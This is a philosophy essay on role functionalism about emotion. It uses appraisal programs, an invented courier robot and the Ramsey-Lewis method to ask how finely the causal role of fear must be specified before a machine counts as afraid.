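# Role Functionalism about Emotion and How Finely the Causal Role Must Be Specified

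## Appraisal software and the question it raises

Role functionalism about emotion is the view in the philosophy of mind that to be afraid or angry is to have an internal state that plays a certain causal role. Roughly, certain things cause the state, and it causes certain others. What the state is made of makes no difference, so it could be made of neurons or, in principle, silicon. Philosophers developed the view for mental states in general, usually with pain and belief as examples, but it has always been incomplete because someone still has to specify the role. A short description of fear, such as that danger causes it and it causes flight, fits many things, including some quite simple computer programs, while a long description may fit only human beings.

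Programs that raise this difficulty have existed since the early 1980s. Their designers borrowed from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories that is fairly easy to turn into code.

### Emotions as evaluations

An appraisal is an evaluation of an event in relation to one's goals, such as whether it is threatening, likely, controllable, or someone's fault. Appraisal theorists hold that emotions arise from these evaluations and not from the events themselves. For example, the same train cancellation distresses a passenger travelling to a job interview and relieves another travelling to a dinner she has been dreading.

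Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, describe what appraisal theories share. According to these theories, a person interprets their relationship with their surroundings, a set of criteria describes that interpretation, and particular emotions go with particular combinations of values on those criteria. The usual criteria include how desirable an event is, how likely it is, who caused it and whether the person can do anything about it. Fear goes with something bad that may happen, and anger goes with something bad that somebody else caused.

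On most accounts, an appraisal is only part of an emotion. Hamilton (2014), in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, lists five components that recur across theories: appraisal, changes in the body and brain, a readiness to act, outward expression, and subjective feeling. A man who hears a stranger slander his mother appraises the remark as an offence against his family and as something he can answer. His body prepares for action, and the urge to retaliate displaces whatever he had meant to say next.

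Theorists disagree about how appraisal relates to emotion. Some think it causes the emotion, others that it is one part of the emotion, and a few that it is the emotion itself. Marsella and Gratch treat it as the cause, as do most people who build appraisal software. If appraisal were the whole of an emotion, software that appraises would be close to having one, but if appraisal is only the cause, the software may have the cause without the emotion. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that many computational models focus on only one or two components of the emotional process, depending on what the application needs.

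### From the theory to working programs

*A computer simulation approach to the study of emotional behavior* (Pfeifer 1982) presents FEELER, an early program made up of if-then rules that operate on a model of the current situation. In one of Pfeifer's examples, the program is carrying out a plan to catch a plane when the taxi gets a flat tyre. One rule generates anger at a person if the current state is bad and that person caused it and was in control. Other rules take anger as input. One sets the goal of harming the culprit (by an insult or a blow, for instance), another sets the goal of reassessing the anger, and a third sets the goal of counting to ten, which gives the anger time to decay. Pfeifer left the choice among these goals to a higher-level mechanism that he had hardly begun to build.

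*The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 1988) became a standard source for programmers, who call its theory the OCC model. The model sorts emotions by whether a person is reacting to an event, somebody's responsibility for an event, or an object. Fear is displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event, and anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of whoever brought it about. Ortony, Clore and Collins left bodily feelings, behaviour and facial expressions out of the sorting because they thought these depended too much on intensity and did not reliably distinguish emotions.

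This suited software well, since a program can hold goals and compare events with them whether or not it has a face. It also limits what we can conclude from the model. Ortony and colleagues open their book by granting that emotions involve feelings, physiology and behaviour as well as cognition. Their scheme is a way of telling emotions apart, and a program that follows it exactly can distinguish fear from anger without necessarily having the feelings, physiology or behaviour that either involves. *GAMYGDALA* (Popescu, Broekens and van Someren, 2013) describes an emotion engine for video games. A developer gives a character goals and marks how each game event bears on them, and the engine returns the matching OCC emotion.

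EMA, short for "emotion and adaptation", leaves less to the developer. The program keeps a running record of what has happened, what is the case now, what may happen next, who intends what, how probable each outcome is and how much the agent wants it. For every relevant item in the record, it computes a set of appraisal values, including desirability, likelihood, controllability and who deserves the blame. It then gives certain patterns of values an emotion label. An undesirable outcome is labelled fear if its likelihood is below 1 and sadness if its likelihood is exactly 1. If another agent caused the outcome and the program's own agent has some control over it, the label is anger.

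The appraisal values guide coping, the psychologists' term for what people do about a stressful situation. The EMA agent moves away from a threat it cannot control and forms a plan when it has some control. It can also change its record of the situation instead of the situation itself, by lowering either its estimate of how likely the bad outcome is (wishful thinking) or the value it puts on the threatened goal. Each of these responses changes the input to the next appraisal, so the process runs in a loop.

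Marsella and Gratch take their worked example from a video they shot in their laboratory. A pigeon flies in through the window, and within 2.6 seconds an actor goes from apparent surprise to fear, raises her umbrella to hit the bird, lowers it and starts to worry about the pigeon. EMA reproduces such a sequence with a single fast appraisal process working on a record that keeps changing. Marsella and Gratch modelled this one clip after the fact, and they offer it as an illustration, not a test.

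Current systems still follow this pattern. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) describes AGIMUD, a text-based multiplayer world in which people and software characters act alongside each other. Each character stores an emotion, either neutral or one of six basic kinds, with an intensity between 0 and 1. An event named "threat_detected" sets the emotion to fear, at an intensity proportional to the danger. Fear makes the character more likely to enter a state named FLEEING, more averse to risk, and less trusting of others. The intensity decays gradually, and each episode lasts for a limited time that increases with its intensity, so strong fear continues for a while after the event that caused it.

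Berga acknowledges that the code does less than the design. Fear is meant to raise the priority of survival goals, but in the current version the priorities are fixed numbers, and an emotion affects only which goals become candidates. To find out what the fear variable does in AGIMUD, one therefore has to look at the connections in the running code, not at the diagram.

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a crowd simulation in which a large language model, rather than rules written by a programmer, links situations to emotions. The model receives a description of an agent's personality, goal and circumstances and returns a target emotional state. About every 3.5 seconds, the software moves the agent's stored state part of the way towards that target.

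### The courier program

All of these systems have too many parts to argue about easily. The courier program is a simpler, invented example similar to GAMYGDALA. It steers a delivery robot through a town. Its one goal is to deliver its parcel undamaged, and the importance of that goal is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A loose dog comes down the street. The program puts the likelihood of losing the parcel at 0.5 and computes

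fear = importance × likelihood of loss = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

The program stores the 0.40 in a variable named "fear". The threshold for retreat is 0.30, so the robot backs away. Then the owner gets hold of the dog, the likelihood of loss falls to 0.1, the variable drops to 0.08, and the robot stops retreating at once. Later, a pedestrian shoves the robot off the kerb. To calculate anger, the program multiplies importance by blame, and it puts the pedestrian's blame at 0.9. The result is 0.72, and the robot plays a recorded protest.

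| Situation | Calculation | Stored value | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog loose | 0.8 × 0.5 | fear = 0.40 | Retreats |
| Dog on its lead | 0.8 × 0.1 | fear = 0.08 | Stops retreating at once |
| Pedestrian shoves it | 0.8 × 0.9 | anger = 0.72 | Protests |

With importance at 0.8, the threshold is a likelihood of 0.375. So for this one goal, a programmer could replace the variable with the rule "retreat if the likelihood of loss exceeds 0.375" and get the same movements. The robot also carries nothing over from one moment to the next, whereas an AGIMUD character would still have had some fear left after the owner caught the dog.

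*A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) also uses a similar calculation, multiplying a value by a probability, for affect, the positive or negative side of experience. Its simulated agent wants to throw a six. Before the agent has a die, its affect is −5, which reflects only its distance from the goal. Once it can throw, a one-in-six chance of a goal worth 1 adds a sixth of a point, raising its affect to about −4.83. If it throws a six, its affect rises to +1.

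They object that much older software works by rules such as "if goal reached, then joy", which attach an emotion to an event as a separate step. In their own model, the calculations that select the action also produce the affect. The objection partly applies to the courier. The robot computes its fear value afresh each time from two numbers, but that value does determine whether it retreats.

### Modelling fear, working like fear, being afraid

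People who talk about such programs tend to run together three claims:

- The courier program models fear.
- The courier program has a state that works like fear.
- The courier program is afraid.

The claim that the courier models fear means that parts of its program represent parts of a theory of fear, so someone could use the program to work out what the theory predicts. A program can also model the emotions of someone else. Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, represent a human user's emotions by four variables from the psychologist Ira Roseman's appraisal theory: whether a situation fits the user's needs, whether it fits the user's goals, who is accountable for it, and how much control the user has. An assistant program can then rule out actions that would put the user in an unwanted emotional state. Nobody would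 infer that the assistant has the sadness it tracks. So one can accept that the courier models fear without accepting that it has fear.

The claim that the robot has a state that works like fear is about causes and effects inside its program. The state resembles fear in that danger raises its value, safety lowers it, and a high value makes the robot withdraw. But the value does not linger, draw processing away from other tasks, or change what the program records or expects. Whether the state works like fear depends on which of these features count, so the claim is not very informative unless the person making it specifies them.

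Without further argument, neither of the other claims implies that the courier is afraid. Many people would immediately deny that it is, on the grounds that the robot feels nothing. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls this the naïve argument: emotions essentially require a capacity to feel, machines cannot feel, so machines cannot have emotions. He disputes the first premise. He argues that anger consists in certain judgements, and that a machine with general intelligence could be angry if it could make those judgements, though he thinks rage does require a feeling. Hamilton also doesn't treat feeling as necessary. He argues that Kismet and Leonardo, two expressive robots from MIT, are capable of emotions because they assign value to events according to their own needs and goals and act on the result.

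Hamilton and Vaidya would probably still disagree about the courier. It assigns a value to the dog in light of its goal and acts on that value, which seems to be what Hamilton requires. Vaidya requires a judgement, and a figure of 0.9 in a blame field is hardly a judgement that somebody has done wrong. So dropping the requirement of feeling doesn't settle the courier's case, which also depends on how much a state has to do, and which other states must accompany it, before it counts as anger or fear.

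### Simulating and instantiating

Behind the step from modelling fear to being afraid there is a more general distinction. To simulate something is to produce a representation whose states correspond to the states of the thing. To instantiate it is to be a real case of it. A spreadsheet that simulates a bankruptcy owes nobody any money. But a phone app that imitates a desk calculator, down to the grey buttons, really does add up, because producing the right sums from the inputs is all there is to adding up in the sense that matters to a shopkeeper. Whether a simulation is also an instance thus varies with what one is simulating, and the word "simulation" does not decide it. (Vaidya's vocabulary differs. He says that a thing "exemplifies" a property where others would say that it instantiates it, and he keeps "instantiate" for the weaker case in which a description is merely true of the thing.)

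A computer that simulates addition actually adds, whereas simulating a storm or a bankruptcy does not produce one. According to Hamilton, John Searle groups emotions with storms and bankruptcies. A functionalist has reason to group them with addition. If being afraid just is having a state with the right causes and effects, then a program that has such a state is actually afraid, whatever its designer intended.

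The designer's choice of words does not help answer this question. If the courier's programmer renamed the variable "x7" or "joy", the robot would still retreat from the same dogs at the same moments. Marsella and Gratch acknowledge that EMA's emotion labels are "primarily a convenience" and that the appraisal values determine how the agent copes. Grouping items under labels does have effects in EMA, because the model adds up the intensities of all items that share a label to get a mood, which then strengthens the items with that label. But the words used as labels have no effect, since swapping "hope" and "fear" throughout the code would leave every sum unchanged.

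Sometimes designers choose the word with an audience in mind. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, wanted to help people who teach robots, since such people often watch a robot fail and conclude that it is not learning. The robot learns by correcting its predictions of reward. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens take the size of the error in each of the last five predictions, average the five, and name the result "Insight", after the human "Aha!" moment:

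Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + |δ₃| + |δ₄| + |δ₅|) / 5

where each δ is one prediction error. Because the bars discard the sign, an unexpected penalty for breaking a vase raises Insight just as an unexpected reward for cleaning up dirt does. That may well be a useful signal for a teacher. It is not evidence that the robot has had an insight. Similarly, in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), "coping potential" is the share of known threats that lie outside the agent's field of view, and the "anxiety" setting penalizes situations in which that share is low.

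The lack of an emotional name doesn't show that a state is not an emotion either. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adapts appraisal to decide when an AI assistant should act unprompted, using variables such as urgency and the risk of acting, and explicitly states that it does not model emotion. If some state in such a system turned out to have the causes and effects that define fear, a functionalist would have to call it fear despite the disclaimer.

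For a functionalist, whether the courier is afraid depends on how much detail the role of fear includes. If fear is whatever state results from danger and leads to retreat, the courier is afraid at 0.40 and no longer afraid at 0.08. If fear must also outlast the danger, narrow attention and affect memory, the courier has never been afraid, though an AGIMUD character might meet the first of these requirements. Functionalism alone gives no reason to prefer one description of the role to the other.

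## Defining an emotion by its causal role

A description of fear must be precise enough to test before anyone can test a program against it. Philosophers have a standard method for making it that precise. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed the method in the 1920s for the theoretical terms of science, and David Lewis adapted it to mental terms. It turns any theory that mentions fear into a definition of fear that contains no mental words.

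### From a theory to a definition

Here is a very small theory:

- Perceived threat causes fear.
- Fear causes avoidance and worry.
- Worry causes checking.

This theory copies the toy theory of pain that Ned Block uses in *Troubles with Functionalism* to explain how to define a mental state by its causal role. In Block's theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Neither theory is complete, but both are easy to work with.

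The small theory defines "fear" and "worry". Readers must already understand "threat", "avoidance" and "checking", which describe what reaches the creature from outside and what it then does. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) calls the words being defined T-terms, because a theory introduces them, and all the others O-terms, for "old" or "original". The O-terms must not refer to mental states, or the definition would explain fear by something equally mental. "Perceived" slightly breaks this rule, and a strict version would instead speak of a threatening thing affecting the creature's eyes, ears or sensors. The small theory also ignores that what threatens someone depends on their goals, which are mental states and would need their own place in the theory.

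Turning the theory into a definition takes four steps:

1. Join the claims into one sentence, with the mental states as nouns: perceived threat causes fear, fear causes avoidance and worry, and worry causes checking.
2. Put a variable in place of each mental noun: perceived threat causes F₁, F₁ causes avoidance and F₂, and F₂ causes checking.
3. Begin the sentence with "there are states F₁ and F₂ such that". The result is the theory's Ramsey sentence.
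4. Add that x is in F₁, the state that took the place of fear.

This gives:

x is afraid if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that perceived threat causes F₁, F₁ causes avoidance and F₂, F₂ causes checking, and x is in F₁.

Everything before the last clause describes how x works in general and is true both of someone dozing on a sofa and of someone facing a dog, so only the last clause distinguishes them. Replacing that clause with "x is in F₂" gives the definition of worry.

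For the general case, Block writes a psychological theory as T(S₁ … Sₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ), where the S's are mental states, the I's inputs and the O's outputs. If F₁ is the variable that replaces "fear", then

x is afraid ⟺ ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ) & x has F₁]

The symbol ⟺ means "if and only if" and ∃ means "there is". The small theory has two mental states, one input (perceived threat), and two outputs (avoidance and checking).

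The courier program does not meet the small theory's definition. Its fear value makes the robot retreat but produces nothing that could serve as F₂. A programmer could put that right in a few lines, by adding a second variable that rises whenever the fear value passes 0.30 and makes the robot's camera sweep the street more often. The extended courier does meet the definition. Relative to the small theory, then, it is afraid whenever a dog pushes the value above 0.30. (Block mentions a similar machine, with artificial skin and a recorded "Ouch", that would satisfy his theory of pain without being in pain.)

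### Why the inner states matter

The definition requires more than the right behaviour. The original courier would move the same way if a simple rule replaced its fear variable. Behaviourists, who define mental states by what a creature tends to do in given circumstances, would have to treat the two versions alike. A functionalist can distinguish them if the theory of fear includes enough about internal processes.

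Ned Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, explains why philosophers gave up on purely behavioural definitions. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she knows it is ice cream and doesn't have a stronger wish to lose weight. Similarly, a man terrified of a dog will stand still if he believes that dogs chase whatever moves. Fear alone doesn't produce any particular behaviour, so a realistic theory would have to specify what fear causes in combination with various beliefs and desires. The small theory's "fear causes avoidance" is too simple for that reason as well.

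Block also recalls Hilary Putnam's example of perfect actors, who feel pain but have all the behavioural dispositions of people who don't. The example refutes a definition of pain in terms of behaviour, but it is less of a problem for a functionalist, who can look for the inner state the actors are hiding.

### Defining several states at once

Role functionalists define fear partly as a cause of worry, and worry partly as an effect of fear. The finished definition contains neither "fear" nor "worry", so it avoids the circularity of a dictionary that defines "husband" as "a man who has a wife" and "wife" as "a woman who has a husband".

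Lewis uses a detective story to show how the variables can pick anything out. A detective explains to the assembled household how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners don't know who X is, and some of what they learn about X is what he did with Z. They can still identify all three, because the story also mentions attics, bombs and times of day, which they already understand. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who did all this, then they are X, Y and Z. The detective could instead have begun "There are three people such that", which would have made his story a Ramsey sentence.

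Block quotes the philosopher D. M. Armstrong making the same point. Armstrong accepted that purpose depends on perception and belief, which in turn depend on purpose, and he concluded that such concepts "must be introduced together or not at all".

The method needs some words to keep their ordinary meanings. Papineau (1996) points out in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that replacing every non-logical word with a variable would leave the theory unable to identify anything. The small theory would be reduced to the claim that some things stand in some relation to some other things, which is true almost everywhere. Papineau adds that the words to keep include "causes" as well as words for observable things.

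Because the theory defines mental states together, Lewis holds that a creature has none of them, including fear and worry, unless its states come close to fitting the theory as a whole. On a strict reading, therefore, the original courier has no fear because nothing in it plays the role of worry, even though part of it does much of what fear does.

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970), Lewis prefers to call this method a vindication, even though it shows how to do without the defined term. If the theory is true of someone, that person really has states that do what fear and worry do, so the method does not do away with fear.

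### What the courier's fear would be

Suppose that the extended courier satisfies the correct theory of fear, whatever that is, and that a dog is loose. The robot is then afraid, and functionalists give two different answers about what its fear is.

To a role functionalist, fear is the higher-level property of having some state that plays fear's causal role. The robot and a frightened postman share this same property, although in the postman something in his brain plays the role.

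To a realizer functionalist, fear is the state that plays the role. In the robot that would be the particular machine state, such as a value above 0.30 in one variable, or the electrical charges that store it. In the postman it would be a neural state. With the small theory as T, the two views are:

Role: fear = the property of being in an F₁ such that, for some F₂, T(F₁, F₂)

Realizer: fear = the F₁ such that, for some F₂, T(F₁, F₂)

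If the owner moves the program to a robot with a different chip, the role functionalist says that the new robot has the same kind of fear as the old one. The realizer functionalist says so only if the state that realizes fear is the stored value and not the charges. It may not be obvious which of the two to count as the realizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) notes that a role's realizer may itself be a functional state relative to a still lower-level description of the system.

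Lewis used the realizer view to argue that mental states are brain states. By definition, a mental state is whatever occupies a certain causal role. If physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies that role, it follows that the mental state is that neural state. One could make the same argument about the courier, with an engineer making the discovery instead of a physiologist.

Block objects that this leaves out what all pains have in common that makes them pains. On his reading, Lewis's claim that pain is a brain state is like the claim that the winning number is 37, which doesn't explain what winning numbers have in common. He also reports that Lewis accepted a role view of *having* pain, as opposed to pain itself. If so, the two sides disagree less than it seems, and in ordinary cases they will agree on whether the courier is afraid.

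Realizer functionalists argue that if the charges in the robot's chip already explain why its wheels turn, the higher-level property that role functionalists identify with fear seems to have nothing left to cause. Role functionalists need to answer this, but they don't have to say that the postman and the robot are in different states when both are afraid.

The word "the" in the realizer formula also causes trouble, because Lewis thinks that a term defined by a role names something only if exactly one thing occupies the role. In the courier, the dog raises the estimated likelihood of loss, which raises the fear value, which makes the robot retreat. The likelihood estimate is therefore also a state that threat causes and that causes retreat. In the extended version it causes the extra camera sweeps too, by way of the fear value. Two states fit F₁, so by Lewis's standard "the courier's fear"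 would name neither. Adding a clause that fear also grows with the importance of what is at stake would exclude the likelihood estimate, because the dog is equally likely to damage a cheap parcel and an expensive one. A realizer functionalist thus needs a theory detailed enough to single out one state, whereas the role formula as it stands requires only that at least one state fits.

### Common sense or scientific psychology

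Both views need a theory to serve as T. Analytic functionalists take it from common sense, because they aim to analyse what words such as "fear" mean. Block calls their view "Functionalism", with a capital F. Psychofunctionalists take T from scientific psychology and treat the claim that fear has a certain role as an empirical hypothesis.

For the common-sense version, Lewis proposes collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect each other, and keeping only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. The platitudes about fear might include that people fear what they take to be dangerous and that frightened people want to get away. Since a few platitudes may be wrong, Lewis suggests requiring only that most of them hold.

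A psychofunctionalist can define an emotion using facts discovered by experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this might make it possible to distinguish depression from sadness or listlessness where common sense can't. It also means dropping states for which there is no scientific evidence, such as hysteria, however firmly people believe in them. But a scientific theory could differ so much from the everyday one that it was no longer about fear. The common-sense version has the opposite problem, since its platitudes may be so easy to satisfy that things without minds satisfy them.

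The choice also affects what can count as an input or an output. Block says that analytic functionalists have to describe inputs and outputs in terms of things anyone can observe, such as nearby objects and movements of the body. The courier has inputs and outputs of this kind, such as a dog in the street and the turning of its wheels. But psychofunctionalists can instead describe inputs and outputs as signals in particular neurons. If they do, the courier's inputs and outputs are enough to rule it out, whatever its internal states are.

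There is not yet a finished scientific theory of emotion to use. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) recommend that researchers set feelings aside for now and study emotions by their causes and effects. They imagine alien scientists with no concept of conscious experience. To explain what animals do, the aliens would have to posit internal states more flexible than reflexes and less flexible than deliberation. Adolphs and Andler think these states would roughly correspond to emotions, and they list features to look for, including persistence and generalization. They accept that a robot could in principle have such states.

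However, the list is meant to separate emotions from other mental states, not fear from other emotions. Adolphs and Andler say explicitly that they don't explain how the role of fear differs from that of disgust. This isn't a failing, because their functionalism is a research method and not a definition. But we don't yet have a psychofunctional role of fear that we could use to decide whether the courier is afraid.

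In a comment on Adolphs and Andler's article, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino objects that the features they list are platitudes of folk psychology, such as that emotions vary in intensity, can be positive or negative, and last from seconds to minutes. A role built from these would belong to analytic functionalism, despite the scientific label. Adolphs and Andler reply that the list starts from folk psychology and science then refines it. That seems a reasonable way to do research, though it makes the distinction between the two kinds of source theory less sharp than Block's definitions suggest.

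### The case of language agents

The choice between these theories already makes a difference for existing software. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, programs that wrap a large language model in further code so that it can observe, remember and plan. Their main examples are the characters of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a text file of memories, including its observations and goals, written in English. The language model selects the relevant memories and writes a plan for the day, which determines what the character does. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into her plans.

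Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether such agents have beliefs and desires. They say the functionalist answer depends on how one specifies the causal role. If one uses Lewis's platitudes, the answer is more or less directly yes, because the designers intended the sentences in memory to work as the platitudes describe. For example, a sentence that records a goal leads the agent to act in ways that, given its other sentences, will achieve the goal. If one uses an empirical theory of human cognition, the answer may well be no, because these agents work so differently from humans internally.

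Their argument for the common-sense verdict relies on what the agents' designers intended. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Lewis's definition concerns what actually causes what. AGIMUD's code, for example, does less than its design specifies. The party is better evidence because the stored goal did shape the character's actions over a long series of conversations. But it is only one case, and someone who believes the agents have desires would want to know how often a stored goal has no effect.

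The result is also hard to extend from desire to fear. In their reply to Scarantino, Adolphs and Andler suggest that common sense contains many platitudes about beliefs and desires but seemingly few about emotions. "If I believe it will rain and want to stay dry, I take an umbrella" has no obvious counterpart for awe. They offer this only as an intuition, and there are probably more platitudes about fear than about most emotions. But if they are right, an analytic functionalist has fewer platitudes with which to define an emotion, so more programs will meet the definition.

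For example, a programmer could write "You are afraid of dogs" into the memory of a language agent that delivers parcels. The agent would probably plan a route round the park, and it might plan to look out for dogs. These plans would meet much of what the small theory requires. Whether the agent would then be afraid depends on what other platitudes about fear are part of common sense. One candidate is that frightened people find it hard to think about anything else.

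### A definition relative to a theory

Some researchers choose a role that suits their purposes. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) assumes functionalism and treats emotions as control processes that influence what a system retrieves from memory, how it evaluates what it retrieves, and which action it selects. It uses three control variables, for valence, arousal and drive, instead of a full list of emotions. The Ramsey-Lewis method would turn this description into a definition as easily as it does common-sense platitudes.

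Block therefore speaks of a state's "Ramsey functional correlate" *with respect to* a theory. This is the property that the definition picks out. It can include at most the aspects of fear that the theory covers, and it may lose some of those. A theory that uses the word "fear" is trivially about creatures that have fear, but once a variable replaces the word, other things can satisfy the theory. For this reason Block thinks it natural to suppose that a mental state and its correlate differ. He describes functionalism as the bold hypothesis that they are the same for some theory. One can accept this hypothesis without knowing which theory that is.

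Papineau argues that this is a general problem with theoretical definitions, since nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong in the definition. He thinks the problem is usually harmless because the possible definitions normally refer to the same thing. That may well be true of human fear, since the definition will probably pick out the same state in the postman with or without the clause about checking. But including the clause changes the answer for the courier, and the method works equally well either way.

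## What makes a functional specification coarse or fine

The grain of a functional specification is how much detail it contains, so whether to include the clause about checking is a choice of grain. For the courier program, what matters is which systems satisfy a specification. This allows a more exact comparison than judging by feel, as people often do, that one description is "high-level" and another "detailed".

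### Comparing two specifications

Specification B is finer than specification A if whatever satisfies B also satisfies A, but not the reverse. In terms of sets,

{x : x satisfies B} ⊂ {x : x satisfies A}

where ⊂ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, which has other members too. The sets must include possible systems as well as existing ones. Otherwise, the grain of a specification could change just because somebody built a new robot.

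In *Specificity and Multiple Realization*, Aizawa says there are more ways to build a powerful engine than a powerful V8, and more ways to build a powerful V8 than a V8 with 350 horsepower. A commenter pointed out that there seem to be unlimited ways to build any of these, so counting them doesn't work. Aizawa then suggested treating the specific kind as a subset of the general one.

Adding a condition to a Ramsey sentence never makes it coarser. Suppose we add to the small theory of fear the condition that F₁ grows with the importance of what is at stake. Any two states that satisfy the longer theory also satisfy the shorter one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a robot could back away from every dog in the same way whatever its parcel was worth.

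The length of a specification is a poor guide to how fine it is. "Fear causes avoidance or freezing" is longer than "fear causes avoidance" but coarser, because an animal that only freezes satisfies the first but not the second.

The comparison also works only for the role functionalist's formula. If Lewis is right that a realizer functionalist needs exactly one state to fit, then extra detail can make a system qualify by ruling out all but one state, as the condition about importance does for the extended courier.

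Grain is also different from tolerance, which is how far a system may depart from a given specification and still count as realizing it.

### Ways of adding detail

The small theory has only two internal states, fear and worry. A larger theory might add hope, relief and the belief that dogs bite, along with the causal links between them. Most people probably mean this when they call a theory of emotion detailed, but there are other ways to make a specification finer.

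Narrowing the inputs and outputs makes a functional specification finer, even if the internal states stay the same. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, give the example of the belief that it is about to rain. We could describe its effect as avoiding getting wet or, more narrowly, as looking for an umbrella. A hen that runs for the barn fits only the broader description. Similarly, a theory of fear could specify the output as "avoidance" or, more narrowly, as "running away on two legs".

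A functional specification can separate species just by describing inputs and outputs narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes Mark Couch's comparison of octopus and primate eyes, which have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently. The eyes therefore respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Both animals see, but whether their eyes have the same function depends on how precisely one describes the light and the response.

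A specification can also include timing and intensity. It might require fear to fade over about a minute, or to double when the danger doubles. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that speed matters to function because what counts as a given behaviour depends partly on when it happens. For example, backing away from a dog an hour after it has gone wouldn't count as avoidance.

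Finally, a specification may cover more counterfactual circumstances, meaning ones that could arise but may never do so. The courier's fear variable and the rule "retreat if the likelihood of loss exceeds 0.375" produce the same movements as long as importance stays at 0.8. Suppose the robot carries a parcel of importance 0.5 and meets a dog that makes the likelihood of loss 0.5. The fear value is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, below the threshold of 0.30, so the original program keeps the robot going. The rule makes it retreat, because 0.5 exceeds 0.375. A specification that covers only parcels of importance 0.8 cannot distinguish the two programs by their behavior, but one that covers all parcels can, even if the robot never carries a less important one.

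A specification can add detail in several ways, so two specifications can differ without either being finer than the other. Suppose one theorist adds persistence to "threat causes avoidance" and another adds dependence on what is at stake. The first specification admits a robot lawnmower that hides in its shed for ten minutes after any loud noise, whatever it was doing, because its alarm outlasts the threat. It excludes the courier, whose fear ends when the threat does. The second specification admits the courier, whose fear depends on what is at stake, and excludes the lawnmower, whose alarm does not.

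Functional specifications are partially ordered by fineness, which means that some pairs can be ranked and others can't. *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration* (Rupert 2022) makes a similar point about the sciences, which might be ranked completely or only in part. Two people can therefore both ask for a more detailed specification of fear and still disagree about whether each borderline machine has it.

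### Five levels for fear

It is still useful to have a single series of specifications in which each adds conditions to the one before:

- **Level 1:** A threat causes an internal state, and that state causes avoidance.
- **Level 2:** The state also depends on goals and beliefs, and it affects at least one other emotion.
- **Level 3:** The state also has effects across the whole system. It outlasts the threat, generalizes across different threats and responses, and shifts attention and memory.
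- **Level 4:** The state also shows the exact patterns that psychologists find in experiments on human fear.
- **Level 5:** The state also causes the bodily changes of human fear.

| | Smoke alarm with sprinklers | Courier program | Mouse | Typical human adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Level 2 | No | Only the extended version | Probably | Yes |
| Level 3 | No | No | Probably | Yes |
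| Level 4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Level 5 | No | No | No | Yes |

The smoke alarm reaches Level 1 only if avoidance includes averting a danger, not just moving away from one. Smoke closes a switch, which opens the valves, and the water puts out the fire. The alarm is fixed to the ceiling, so it cannot move away.

At Level 2, the courier's fear depends on a goal (delivering the parcel) and on an estimate of the likelihood of loss, which must count as a belief. The original program fails because its fear value affects no other emotion. The extended program's fear value raises a second variable that plays the role of worry, so the program passes, but only if the theory requires very little of beliefs and worries. The Ramsey-Lewis method defines all these states together, so a more demanding account of belief would also make the specification of fear finer. Requiring fear to change beliefs and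 goals would make it finer too. In EMA, Marsella and Gratch's appraisal program, fear can change both as a way of coping.

A mouse probably reaches Level 3. Level 4 excludes it because the human patterns include how people rate their own fear and how quickly they pick out a frightening word in a list. Experiments usually report averages, which few individuals match exactly, so Level 4 may have to allow some deviation from those averages for even a human being to reach it.

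*Towards a comparative science of emotion* lists changes in heart rate, voice and posture among the signs of human fear, along with increased activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. These belong to Level 5. A frightened mouse also has a racing heart, but it fails Level 5 because each level includes the earlier ones. If we added the bodily changes directly to Level 3, the mouse would meet many of them, while a program that exactly matched human performance in experiments would fail. The order of Levels 4 and 5 is therefore a choice rather than a fact about fear.

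### What Level 3 requires

Level 3 draws on the list of features that Adolphs and Andler made by going through clear examples of emotions and asking what the examples had in common. As Scarantino summarizes it in his comment on their article, emotions

- vary in intensity
- can be positive or negative
- require an appraisal of the stimulus
- last from seconds to minutes
- can have many different causes and many different effects
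- engage the whole organism, unlike reflexes
- break in on what the creature is doing, though it can regulate them
- have expressions that can communicate.

Level 3 specifies "engage the whole organism" as effects on attention and memory. This fits Adolphs and Andler's view that emotions are causally connected to other cognitive states as well as to behaviour.

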